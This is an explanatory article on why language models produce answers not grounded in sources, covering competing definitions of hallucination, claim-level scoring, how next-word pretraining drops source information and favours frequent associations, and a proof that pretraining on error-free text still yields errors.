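# Ungrounded outputs in language models: why answers not tied to sources are hard to guard against

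## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in a source?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. An answer is grounded when a reader could open an identifiable source and find support there for what the answer states. Many answers have no such support, and readers cannot tell this from the wording. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and none of them searched the web. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that the letters most commonly stand for the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the initials and which it said was listed on the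 New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; a figure in the paper gives the meaning as Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots admitted ignorance or asked where the letters came from, as a careful human assistant would have done.

A language model works by predicting the next word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each word that could follow; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (The units are really tokens, which may be pieces of words.) Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a whole text:

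p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model learns these probabilities in a first stage called pretraining. Developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives higher probability to the words that came next. The result behaves like a very capable autocomplete. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods, which include further training on example responses and reinforcement learning from people's judgements of the model's answers.

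A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and the PGGB answers came from there. A user can also paste a document, such as a report, into the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant pages and adds them to the input before the model answers. The model still predicts one word after another, but its predictions now depend on the document too, and a reader can check the answer against it. This check remains necessary because the weights also contribute to the answer.

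### Grounded and factual

A claim is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not anyone gives a source for it. Many claims are both factual and grounded, but a claim can be one without the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 116 works, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a user who asks who holds it now. An answer that copies the name from the passage is faithful to the passage but out of date. An answer with the newer name may be correct, but the passage does not support it. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, the old name would have been correct.

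That leaves four combinations. The simplest is a claim that is both true and supported, such as the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the reader only has to subtract.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give a good example of a true but unsupported claim in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They had several systems summarize a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system wrote of the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, but the article doesn't mention it. The same summary also called him "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination, all in the same tone. A reader could confirm the year elsewhere, but then the reader would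 be supplying the source. Likewise, if one of the chatbots had answered "Production Guild of Great Britain" from its weights without giving a source, the answer would have been correct, but its reader would have had no better reason to believe it than to believe in the Perfect Guard Group Buy. The three answers the chatbots did give were both false and unsupported, which is the worst class.

A false claim can also have a source. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, an eye complaint supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024, Smithsonian magazine reports, her team published two blog posts about it and posted two papers on a preprint server, where scientists share work that has not been peer reviewed. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted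 to show students how text from the open web ends up in language models. She left plenty of clues that the disease was fake: the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university does not exist, the methods section says the entire paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still picked up the disease, though they never suggested it first. When a user described pink eyelids, they suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and they mentioned bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and reported long hours at a screen.

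The preprints are awkward support, since anyone who read as far as the methods would have found the denial. But a peer-reviewed article then cited the disease as an emerging condition. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the notice that withdrew the article on 30 March 2026, gives the reason as three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease"; the article's authors disagreed with the decision. Until then, a chatbot could have cited the article to support its claim, and a conscientious reader who followed the reference would have come away believing in bixonimania, because checking an answer against its source doesn't catch errors in the source itself.

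### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers mostly study these failures under the name hallucination, but they do not agree on what the word covers. Kalai and colleagues avoid the question, since their theorems about pretraining assume only that some set of outputs counts as errors. To interpret a published hallucination rate, a reader has to know what the researchers compared the output with.

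Early work on summarization checked each summary against the document it summarized. Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the article. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, as when one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the article names him as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the article, such as the year 2016. The definition covers even true additions, which they call factual hallucinations and accept when they improve the summary. Their annotators read summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems date from 2020, so these rates are out of date, but researchers still use the terms.

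Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to dialogue, translation and other tasks, and defined it more sharply. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the source dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of an article that never mentions them. Both the earlier distinction and this version assume a source document. When someone asks a chatbot a question without providing one, every factual claim in the reply is extrinsic, whether or not it is true.

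Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, require the system to supply a passage along with its statement. The statement passes their test, Attributable to Identified Sources, if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s the statement. The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes when checked against the Wikipedia paragraph supplied as its source. Some cases call for judgement. A passage that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the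 reader knows that these are the three films. This definition comes closest to the everyday sense of a grounded answer. It deliberately leaves the quality of the source and the truth of the claim to other measures.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges an answer against the model's training data and whatever the user has put in the input. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 states in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The statement is false, but it is not a hallucination under this standard because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination. This standard, which *HalluHard* (2026) also adopts in its test of multi-turn conversations, has the advantage of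 faulting a model only for departing from material it had access to. It is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. *HalluLens* therefore uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model has seen and invented names for what it cannot have seen. Agreement with training data also doesn't help readers check an answer, since it gives them no source to consult.

A more general scheme comes from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarization might call that a hallucination, while a specialist in question answering might not. The scheme makes evaluators declare three things in advance: a reference world W, which fixes what is true; a view, meaning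 the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when sources disagree. Each claim c in the output y, given the input x, then gets one of the values true, false or unknown, and

y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in y has T(x, c) = false,

where T is the truth function that W and P determine.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme in grid games, chess and recorded command-line sessions, where the correct answer follows from the known state of the environment. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 erred on 5.0% of questions overall, but on 0.4% of questions about things in plain view and 25.3% of those about the consequences of actions, so a single hallucination rate can hide large differences between types of question. Outside such closed worlds, nobody has a complete list of what is true. The treatment of "unknown"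 claims matters more for grounding. In one of the worked examples in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a model says that Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. No source supports or refutes the figure, so the definition does not count it as a hallucination, although a reader who wants sources would consider it a clear failure.

For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters because a reader who sees "I am not sure" is warned to check the answer.

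The paper also divides confident errors into two kinds. An error is a "semantic illusion" if the model gives the correct answer under some rewording of the question, or some change of instruction or sampling setting, that adds no information. The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Otherwise, the error is a "confabulation". About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels, though trying more can still change a confabulation's label to illusion. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models, mitigation worked far better on illusions than on confabulations, and the detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Applying their definition still requires knowing the correct answer, and it doesn't take sources into account, so a lucky guess isn't counted as an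 error.

We can compare the definitions on two claims. The first is that bixonimania is a real disease, and its source is the journal article that has since been retracted. The second is that the London election took place in 2016, and its source is the BBC article.

| Definition | What a claim must match | Bixonimania is real (false, source agrees) | The year 2016 (true, source silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
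| Maynez and colleagues, Ji and colleagues | The document in the input | Passes | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Rashkin and colleagues | The passage the system supplies | Passes | Fails |
| Bang and colleagues | Training data and input | Passes | Hallucination, as the input does not support it |
| Liu and colleagues | The declared reference world | Passes against the article, fails against medicine | Unknown against the article, true against the election record |
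| Kim and colleagues | The correct answer | Hallucination, if stated confidently | Passes |

### Why evaluators score claim by claim

Most of these definitions apply to single claims, and real answers contain many. In another worked example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company called TechCorp missed its revenue forecast, that its chief executive, Jane Smith, attributed the shortfall to supply chain disruptions, and that the stock fell 8%. A model's summary includes the sentence "CEO Jane Smith praised the company's strong performance despite supply chain challenges." It can be split into four claims:

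- Jane Smith is TechCorp's chief executive. The article supports this.
- TechCorp had supply chain problems. The article supports this.
- TechCorp performed strongly. The article reports the opposite.
- Smith praised that performance. In the article she was explaining a shortfall.

A verdict on the whole sentence would have to be "unsupported", which hides the fact that half of it stands. The mixture is common. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 separate facts in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of its sentences combined supported facts with unsupported ones. Their score is the share of an answer's atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, that a chosen source supports:

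score = (number of supported facts) ÷ (number of facts)

The TechCorp sentence would get 2/4. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58%. The score measures support from one chosen source, not truth, despite its name. Min and colleagues state that it assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts weigh the same, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but the TechCorp sentence breaks the second, since an investor would care far more about a false report of strong results than about the chief executive's job title. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

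Evaluators now usually have a language model split the answer into claims, too. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for the output: one checkable assertion per claim, coverage of the whole sentence, no lost names, and no near-duplicates. Ambiguous sentences are harder to split, so Claimify, the splitting method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), looks for sentences with several plausible readings that the context cannot settle. When the text is clear, the software does well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two of its authors of 410 automatically split claims from 15 answers. One claim misreported the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and three claims were missing. The sample is small, and the check measured only whether the claims matched the answer, not whether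 the answer was any good. Hedges need particular care. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true", because dropping "likely" attributes to the model a confident assertion that it never made.

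## Why does learning word patterns produce claims with no source behind them?

Much of what a language model can state without being given a document comes from pretraining, where the only task is to predict the next word. This explains why a model can give a date of birth it never learned, and why a model that did learn the date usually can't name the page it came from.

### One prediction, step by step

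Suppose a page of the training text includes the sentence "Lora Johnston was born on May 30, 1989." Johnston is a fictitious person from an experiment in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024), so a model can learn her birthday only from that page. During pretraining, the model has to predict each token on the page once, except the first, from the tokens before it. For example, it receives "Lora Johnston was born on" and has to predict "May".

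Given the text so far, s, the model computes a score f(s, y) for every word y in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y | s) = exp f(s, y) ÷ Σ exp f(s, y′)

where the sum runs over all the words y′ in the vocabulary. The training program then works out the loss, a number that is small when the model gave a high probability to the word that really came next:

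loss = −log p(May | Lora Johnston was born on)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for "May" gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of one in twelve gives 2.48. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This raises the score of "May" in proportion to 1 − p(May) and lowers every other word's score in proportion to the probability it had. Then the program moves on to the next exercise. The training text of Olmo-7B, whose developers published their data, has about three trillion tokens.

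Now take a model that has not learned Johnston's birthday, either because the page was missing from its data or because a single pass over the page changed the weights too little. From thousands of other biographies it has still learned that a month usually follows "was born on". If birthdays fall evenly over the year, simple arithmetic gives the average loss for different ways of predicting the month:

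| Prediction for the next word | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The same probability for each of the twelve months | 2.48 |
| Half the probability on a phrase such as "an unknown date", the rest shared equally by the months | 3.18 |
| 90% on one favourite month, the rest shared equally by the others | 4.32 |

A model gets the lowest loss by spreading the probability over all the plausible answers. Moving half of it to an admission of ignorance raises the loss, because these biographies never continue that way. Real biographies occasionally do, and a passage about Dante in one of the papers discussed below gives his birth date as unknown. But the gap there is in the historical record, so a model trained on such sentences learns to write "unknown" about people like Dante, regardless of whether its own weights hold the date.

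When the model writes an answer, the software picks a month from this spread of probabilities, then a day that fits the month, then a year, and the reader sees something like "March 12, 1987". The sentence would look the same if the model had learned the date, and the reader can't see how widely the probability was spread across possible dates.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process in small models trained on invented biographies. At first the models learned only how dates, cities and employers were distributed overall. Their loss fell to the level of an ideal predictor that knows nothing about any individual, which for the months in the table would be 2.48. It stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and then the models began to connect names with facts. As soon as they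 did, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the data. The even spread in the table is therefore a favourable case, because a model that has learned many real birthdays may put most of its probability on one date for someone not in its training data.

### What happens to the source

The loss depends on the preceding text and the next word. It has no term for the page the sentence came from, who wrote it or how reliable that person was. A sentence leads to the same adjustment whether it appears in an encyclopedia or a forum post, as long as the preceding words are the same. The adjustments from all the pages add up in one shared set of weights, a process Zucchet and colleagues call lossy compression. After training, the weights may favour "May 30" for Johnston, but they hold no entry that links the date to a page. Researchers with access to the training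 text can search it for matching passages afterwards, but that search is separate from answering the question.

Training text does name sources, in bylines, links and reference lists. A model learns to predict these like any other words, so it can produce a reference by association too. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, without web search, was asked to summarize a paper from its link on the preprint server arXiv. It described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which is a famous work on training neural networks. The researchers then kept fragments of the link and replaced the rest of the request, in one case with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. GPT-4o still answered with the Adam paper.

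Could training preserve the source? Khalifa and colleagues tried it by changing the documents. Ordinary pretraining looks for the weights that maximize

Σ log P(xᵢ)

over the documents xᵢ. They gave each document an identifier, wrote it into the text and trained on the altered version in the same way. The page about Johnston also covers three other people, and its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first letters of the four surnames. In some versions the identifier stood at the beginning or end of the page, in others after every sentence. A second round of training taught the model to answer questions and add the identifier of a supporting page. The model could then cite pages that had played no part in the second round, with reasonable accuracy and little damage to its general ability to predict text.

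So a neural network can store a link between a fact and a document if developers put the link into the training text. But the test was easy. The corpus had 100,000 short synthetic pages, and each fact appeared on only one. Even then, the model needed several reshuffled copies of a page to learn from it. On the real web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, some of them copied from others, and it isn't obvious which one a model should learn to cite.

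### When a frequent association overrides a correct fact

The missing record matters more because models often state things that no page stated. They do this because learning which words tend to appear together also lowers the loss. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied this in GPT-J, an early open model with six billion parameters. They could count how many documents mention both the subject of a question and each possible answer because the model's training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public.

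When asked where Tim Mitchell was born, GPT-J answered London. The correct answer is Detroit. In the Pile, 19 documents mention both Tim Mitchell and Detroit, while 246 mention him and London, so a program that ranked cities by these counts alone would favour London by about 13 to 1. But a document that mentions both Tim Mitchell and London might describe a concert or an office there, or concern another man of the same name. The claim that he was born in London may therefore have no source, even though 246 documents link the name to the city. GPT-J made similar errors about Bell Labs, which it assigned to Google (5,167 documents mentioning both) instead of Nokia (1,744), and about *La Promesse*, which it placed in France (3,420) instead of Belgium (87).

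In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the answer it gave shared more documents with the subject than the correct one did. The figure was 95% for the rarest facts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the right answer almost never appears alongside the subject, nearly any wrong answer will appear alongside it more often. Stronger evidence is that, even for these rare facts, the wrong answer occurred on average in about a quarter of the documents that mentioned the subject. GPT-J was choosing words strongly associated with the subject, which usually works. When Kang and Choi took a list of answers suited to each question and chose the one that shared the most documents with the subject, they got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did.

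Language models are least accurate on facts that appear rarely in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. With 10,000 such documents, it answered more than 55% correctly. The difficulty of the rare questions probably doesn't explain the gap, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those questions. The paper also compares two versions of a smaller model, one trained on the full data and one trained without the documents relevant to selected questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, which is good evidence that the documents themselves made the difference.

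Sun and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In a simplified version of the network, the pull that training exerts on the link between a word pattern and the word after it has an upper limit:

pull ≤ constant × (frequency of the pattern) × (gap between the model's prediction and the data)

If one pattern occurs in one passage out of a thousand and another in one out of a million, an equally large error on the rarer pattern can contribute only a thousandth as much to changes in the model's weights. Training can therefore reach a low overall loss while the model still predicts rare facts poorly.

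A model can also learn a plain statement more shallowly than its answers to simple questions suggest. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) further trained existing models on invented facts, for instance that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. After seeing each fact in ten direct phrasings, LLaMA 3 8B answered every simple question correctly. But it gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It scored 38.8% on questions that needed two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

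The researchers then trained the same model on roundabout text. One passage gives London, Paris and Rome each a colour, with green for Paris, and adds that the capital of France has the colour green. Counting shared words no longer helps, since all three cities appear next to France equally often. When invented facts were written in this form, the score on two-step questions rose to 92.5%. The model could learn usable facts, but direct statements let it reach a low loss without doing so. The experiment covered only 20 pairs of facts and a short extra round of training. In pretraining, common facts appear in many different forms, so this weakness probably affects rare facts most.

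These older models are small or weak by the standards of 2026, but the pattern has persisted in later experiments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because the country outweighed the word "singer". To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial text containing pairs of patterns with most of their words in common. As an everyday equivalent, a model that has seen "Happy New Year" far more often than "Happy Groundhog Day" may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They divided the rate of such mistakes by the rate at which the model gave the popular answer where it belonged. The resulting ratio R followed

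R = α log(P ÷ P₀)

where P is how many times more common the popular pattern is, and α and P₀ are constants. Every tenfold increase in P thus adds the same amount to R. The errors occurred although the training text contained no false statements.

R also rose with model size. This is compatible with the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that larger models answer more questions correctly, because a larger model can get more facts right overall and still confuse pairs that differ in a single word. The models in the overshadowing experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest systems.

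Sun and colleagues came closest to connecting particular errors with particular training text. In one example, Olmo-7B had to complete a passage about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". One correct answer is Elvis Crespo. When they added the sentence "He never watched the Lion King", the model became more likely to write "Elton John", who composed songs for that film but was not born in New York. They measured the strength of such a trigger as

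Ψ = log [P(answer | trigger in the input) ÷ P(answer)]

so that Ψ is above zero when the trigger makes the answer more likely. They then took a range of known errors, found the words that set each one off and inserted these words into otherwise different prompts. The errors tended to come back most often where the trigger and the wrong answer also went together in Olmo's training documents, with a correlation of 0.72. This is a strong relationship, though it comes from one small model and does not by itself prove that the documents caused the errors.

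A strong association can also lead a model to give a wrong answer a higher probability. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. It measured the popularity of a person or place by its coverage across Wikipedia's language editions. Depending on the topic, 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. The tendency was clearest for basketball players, where a small set of well-known cities appeared repeatedly among the wrong answers, but the typical wrong film director was less well known than the right one. For films and songs, the models gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that shared more Wikipedia pages with the film or song, and this pattern was no weaker in larger models of the same family. A developer who used the model's own probabilities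 to filter out bad answers would miss many of the errors that rest on strong associations.

### Errors about facts the model knows

Larger models and more data have greatly raised average accuracy since 2023, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey from Google (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), finds persistent failures on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent facts. Two other papers from 2026 suggest that associations can also cause errors when a model has learned the relevant fact.

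In July, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people and then a detail that rules one of them out. In the paper's example, a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The words "special relativity" are strongly associated with Einstein, so a model that relies on that association will choose him despite the "not". Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low error rate may overstate its accuracy.

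The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately. In more than half of GPT-5.2's errors, the model answered both of these simpler questions correctly, so it had the facts but did not use them in the comparison. Across all the models and settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. Putting profiles of both scientists into the prompt removed every error in six of the eight settings and left at most 3.4% in the others. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 and slightly raised Gemini's.

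Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so these results don't fit a simple rule that the more famous name wins. Hu and colleagues suspect the errors come from narrower associations between a person and a certain prize, post or field. They found the same kind of mistake in a set of 500 everyday questions, with error rates between 3.6% and 36.4%. In their opening example, a car wash is 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to get there too. Since they designed the questions as traps, the rates give little indication of how often such errors occur in ordinary use. They also couldn't count anything in the training data, which the companies keep private, so frequency is a likely explanation here but hasn't been demonstrated.

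In September, an overlapping team filled part of this gap with open models. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) begin with a question about which musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton. Both men recorded for the label, but the researchers suggest that the training text links it more strongly with Clapton. To test whether frequency can cause such a preference, they invented 50 pairs of people, trained three models further on facts about them and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The greater the difference in frequency, the more the models favoured the person linked with the more frequent fact. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. The extra training changed only the last four layers of each model, so the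 experiment shows that frequency can shift answers, but not how much it does so in full pretraining.

The paper also shows that associations are not a defect in themselves. When a model freely described the two people in a question, it mentioned the shared keyword more often for one than for the other, by 34 percentage points for questions it had got wrong and 32 for questions it had got right. Errors arose when associations pointing to the wrong person outweighed the evidence for the right one.

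Tong and colleagues sort errors into four kinds. The model may lack the fact, have learned it wrongly, have learned it correctly but follow a distracting cue, or switch between lines of reasoning. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, 48% of errors came from wrong knowledge, 37% from missing knowledge and 11% from distraction. On the questions about scientists, distraction accounted for 35%. Most errors on ordinary trivia therefore came from wrong or missing knowledge, as with Lora Johnston's invented birthday, rather than from distraction, as with the choice of Einstein over Fermi.

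### Are language models "stochastic parrots"?

Some critics take evidence of this kind to mean that language models know nothing at all. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They argue that a model stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". On their account, the model connects words only with other words, and readers supply the meaning, as people readily do with fluent text.

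Several findings above fit this description. A model that gives "Copperton" the same probability after "is" and "is not" has learned little beyond which words go together. Likewise, saying that a singer never watched *The Lion King* gives no reason to think of Elton John.

Defenders of the models reply that predicting the next word is only the training task and does not determine what a network must compute to do it well. Researchers trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The journalist Kelsey Piper adds that the parrot description covers only pretraining, not post-training, in which models learn to prefer accurate answers. Critics answer that a model can pass many tests through shortcuts,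 as the two-step questions about Andoria illustrate. But language models now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. These proofs can't have been in the training text, and a reader can check every step.

The claim that models only recombine word forms is therefore hard to defend in general, although it describes some of their behaviour well. The network that failed on Andoria after reading direct statements did well after reading indirect ones, and GPT-5.2 often knew the facts about the scientists it mixed up. Models hold a great deal of usable knowledge but sometimes fall back on cruder associations.

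This dispute matters less for grounding than one might expect. If Bender and Gebru are right, a model's statements have no connection to any source unless someone supplies one. Even if they are wrong, and a model may know that Lora Johnston was born on May 30, 1989, and reason correctly from it, its answer still comes without a source that a reader could check, because ordinary pretraining did not store one. People often can't name their sources either, and few could say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France.

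Greater ability helps most when a model can include the support for a claim in its answer. A mathematician can check a new proof without knowing where the model learned its methods, because the argument is on the page. But nobody can derive a date of birth from other facts, so a reader who doubts it needs a record, and a model that reasons better from the same weights still can't provide one.

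## Would ungrounded claims remain if the training text were free of errors?

Language models repeat some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, because their training text contains them. Cleaner text would reduce these errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove in their *Nature* paper that others would remain. A model pretrained on error-free text should still state falsehoods, and statistics of the training text give an estimate of how often. The result does not depend on the network's design or on models writing one word at a time.

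The proof takes some care because some possible models never make errors. A program that only writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that copies random pages of its error-free training text. But both predict new text poorly, and pretraining optimizes for prediction. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, since error-free text contains no false statements, but it would need far more data than anyone could collect. The theorems therefore concern models that predict well after training on a large but limited sample.

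### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Admissions of ignorance count as valid. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that never produces an error. The model has its own distribution, here called q, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

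err = q(E)

They then consider a different task, which is to look at a text and decide whether it is valid. In each round of this test, a coin toss determines where the text comes from. On heads it is a valid text drawn from p, and on tails it is an error picked at random from E, with every error equally likely. A language model can do this task without further training. The rule is to label a text x valid if

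q(x) > 1 ÷ |E|

where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. A random pick produces any particular error with probability 1 ÷ |E|, so the rule accepts the texts that the model would write more often than that.

Theorem 1 connects the two tasks. For any model,

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of test texts that the rule mislabels. The term δ measures calibration. If T is the set of texts above the cutoff, then δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, the gap between T's share of the model's output and T's share of the training distribution.

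For example, suppose the texts are the 365 possible statements of one person's date of birth, and the model has no information about which is true. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. This is correct for the 364 false dates and wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No text lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

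The proof treats the texts above and below the cutoff separately. The misclassified texts above it are errors that the model writes with a probability greater than 1 ÷ |E|. Each of these errors appears in the test with probability 1 ÷ (2|E|), so together they add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Below the cutoff, the misclassified texts are valid ones to which the model gives low probability. Let B be the set of texts below the cutoff. Since p never produces errors, the valid texts in B have a total probability of p(B) in the training distribution, and they add half of that to the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, the model gives the texts in B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each gets a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|, so the valid texts account for only a small part of the total,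 at most |V| ÷ |E|. The rest must go to errors. Adding the parts above and below the cutoff gives the theorem.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem would have little force if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining makes it small. Suppose the texts above the cutoff make up 80% of the training distribution, but the model gives them a total probability of only 70%. Now multiply the probabilities of all these texts by a number s slightly above 1 and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the loss changes at the rate

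q(T) − p(T) = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1

so a small increase in s lowers the loss. Training consists of a search for small changes that lower the loss, and any network flexible enough to make this adjustment would make it. When no such improvement remains, δ is zero.

This is a weak kind of calibration, like requiring only that a weather forecaster's average chance of rain match the share of rainy days. A model that has learned nothing can meet it by giving every text the same probability. The pretrained GPT-4 model showed a related form of calibration on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match became worse after reinforcement learning.

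The argument has a gap in practice, because training lowers the loss on a finite sample, not on the whole distribution. Zucchet and colleagues found that their small models became overconfident about people who were not in the data. Overconfidence increases δ, which weakens the bound without making the answers more accurate. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong birthday has a δ of 1.

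### Facts that follow no pattern

Given Theorem 1, the question becomes which statements are hard to classify. A good model can recognize misspellings it has never seen, because correct spelling follows patterns that it can learn from examples, but birthdays follow no such pattern. To study facts without such a pattern, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training text consists of N questions with responses, some of which may be "I don't know". People then ask the model questions in the same proportions as in the training text.

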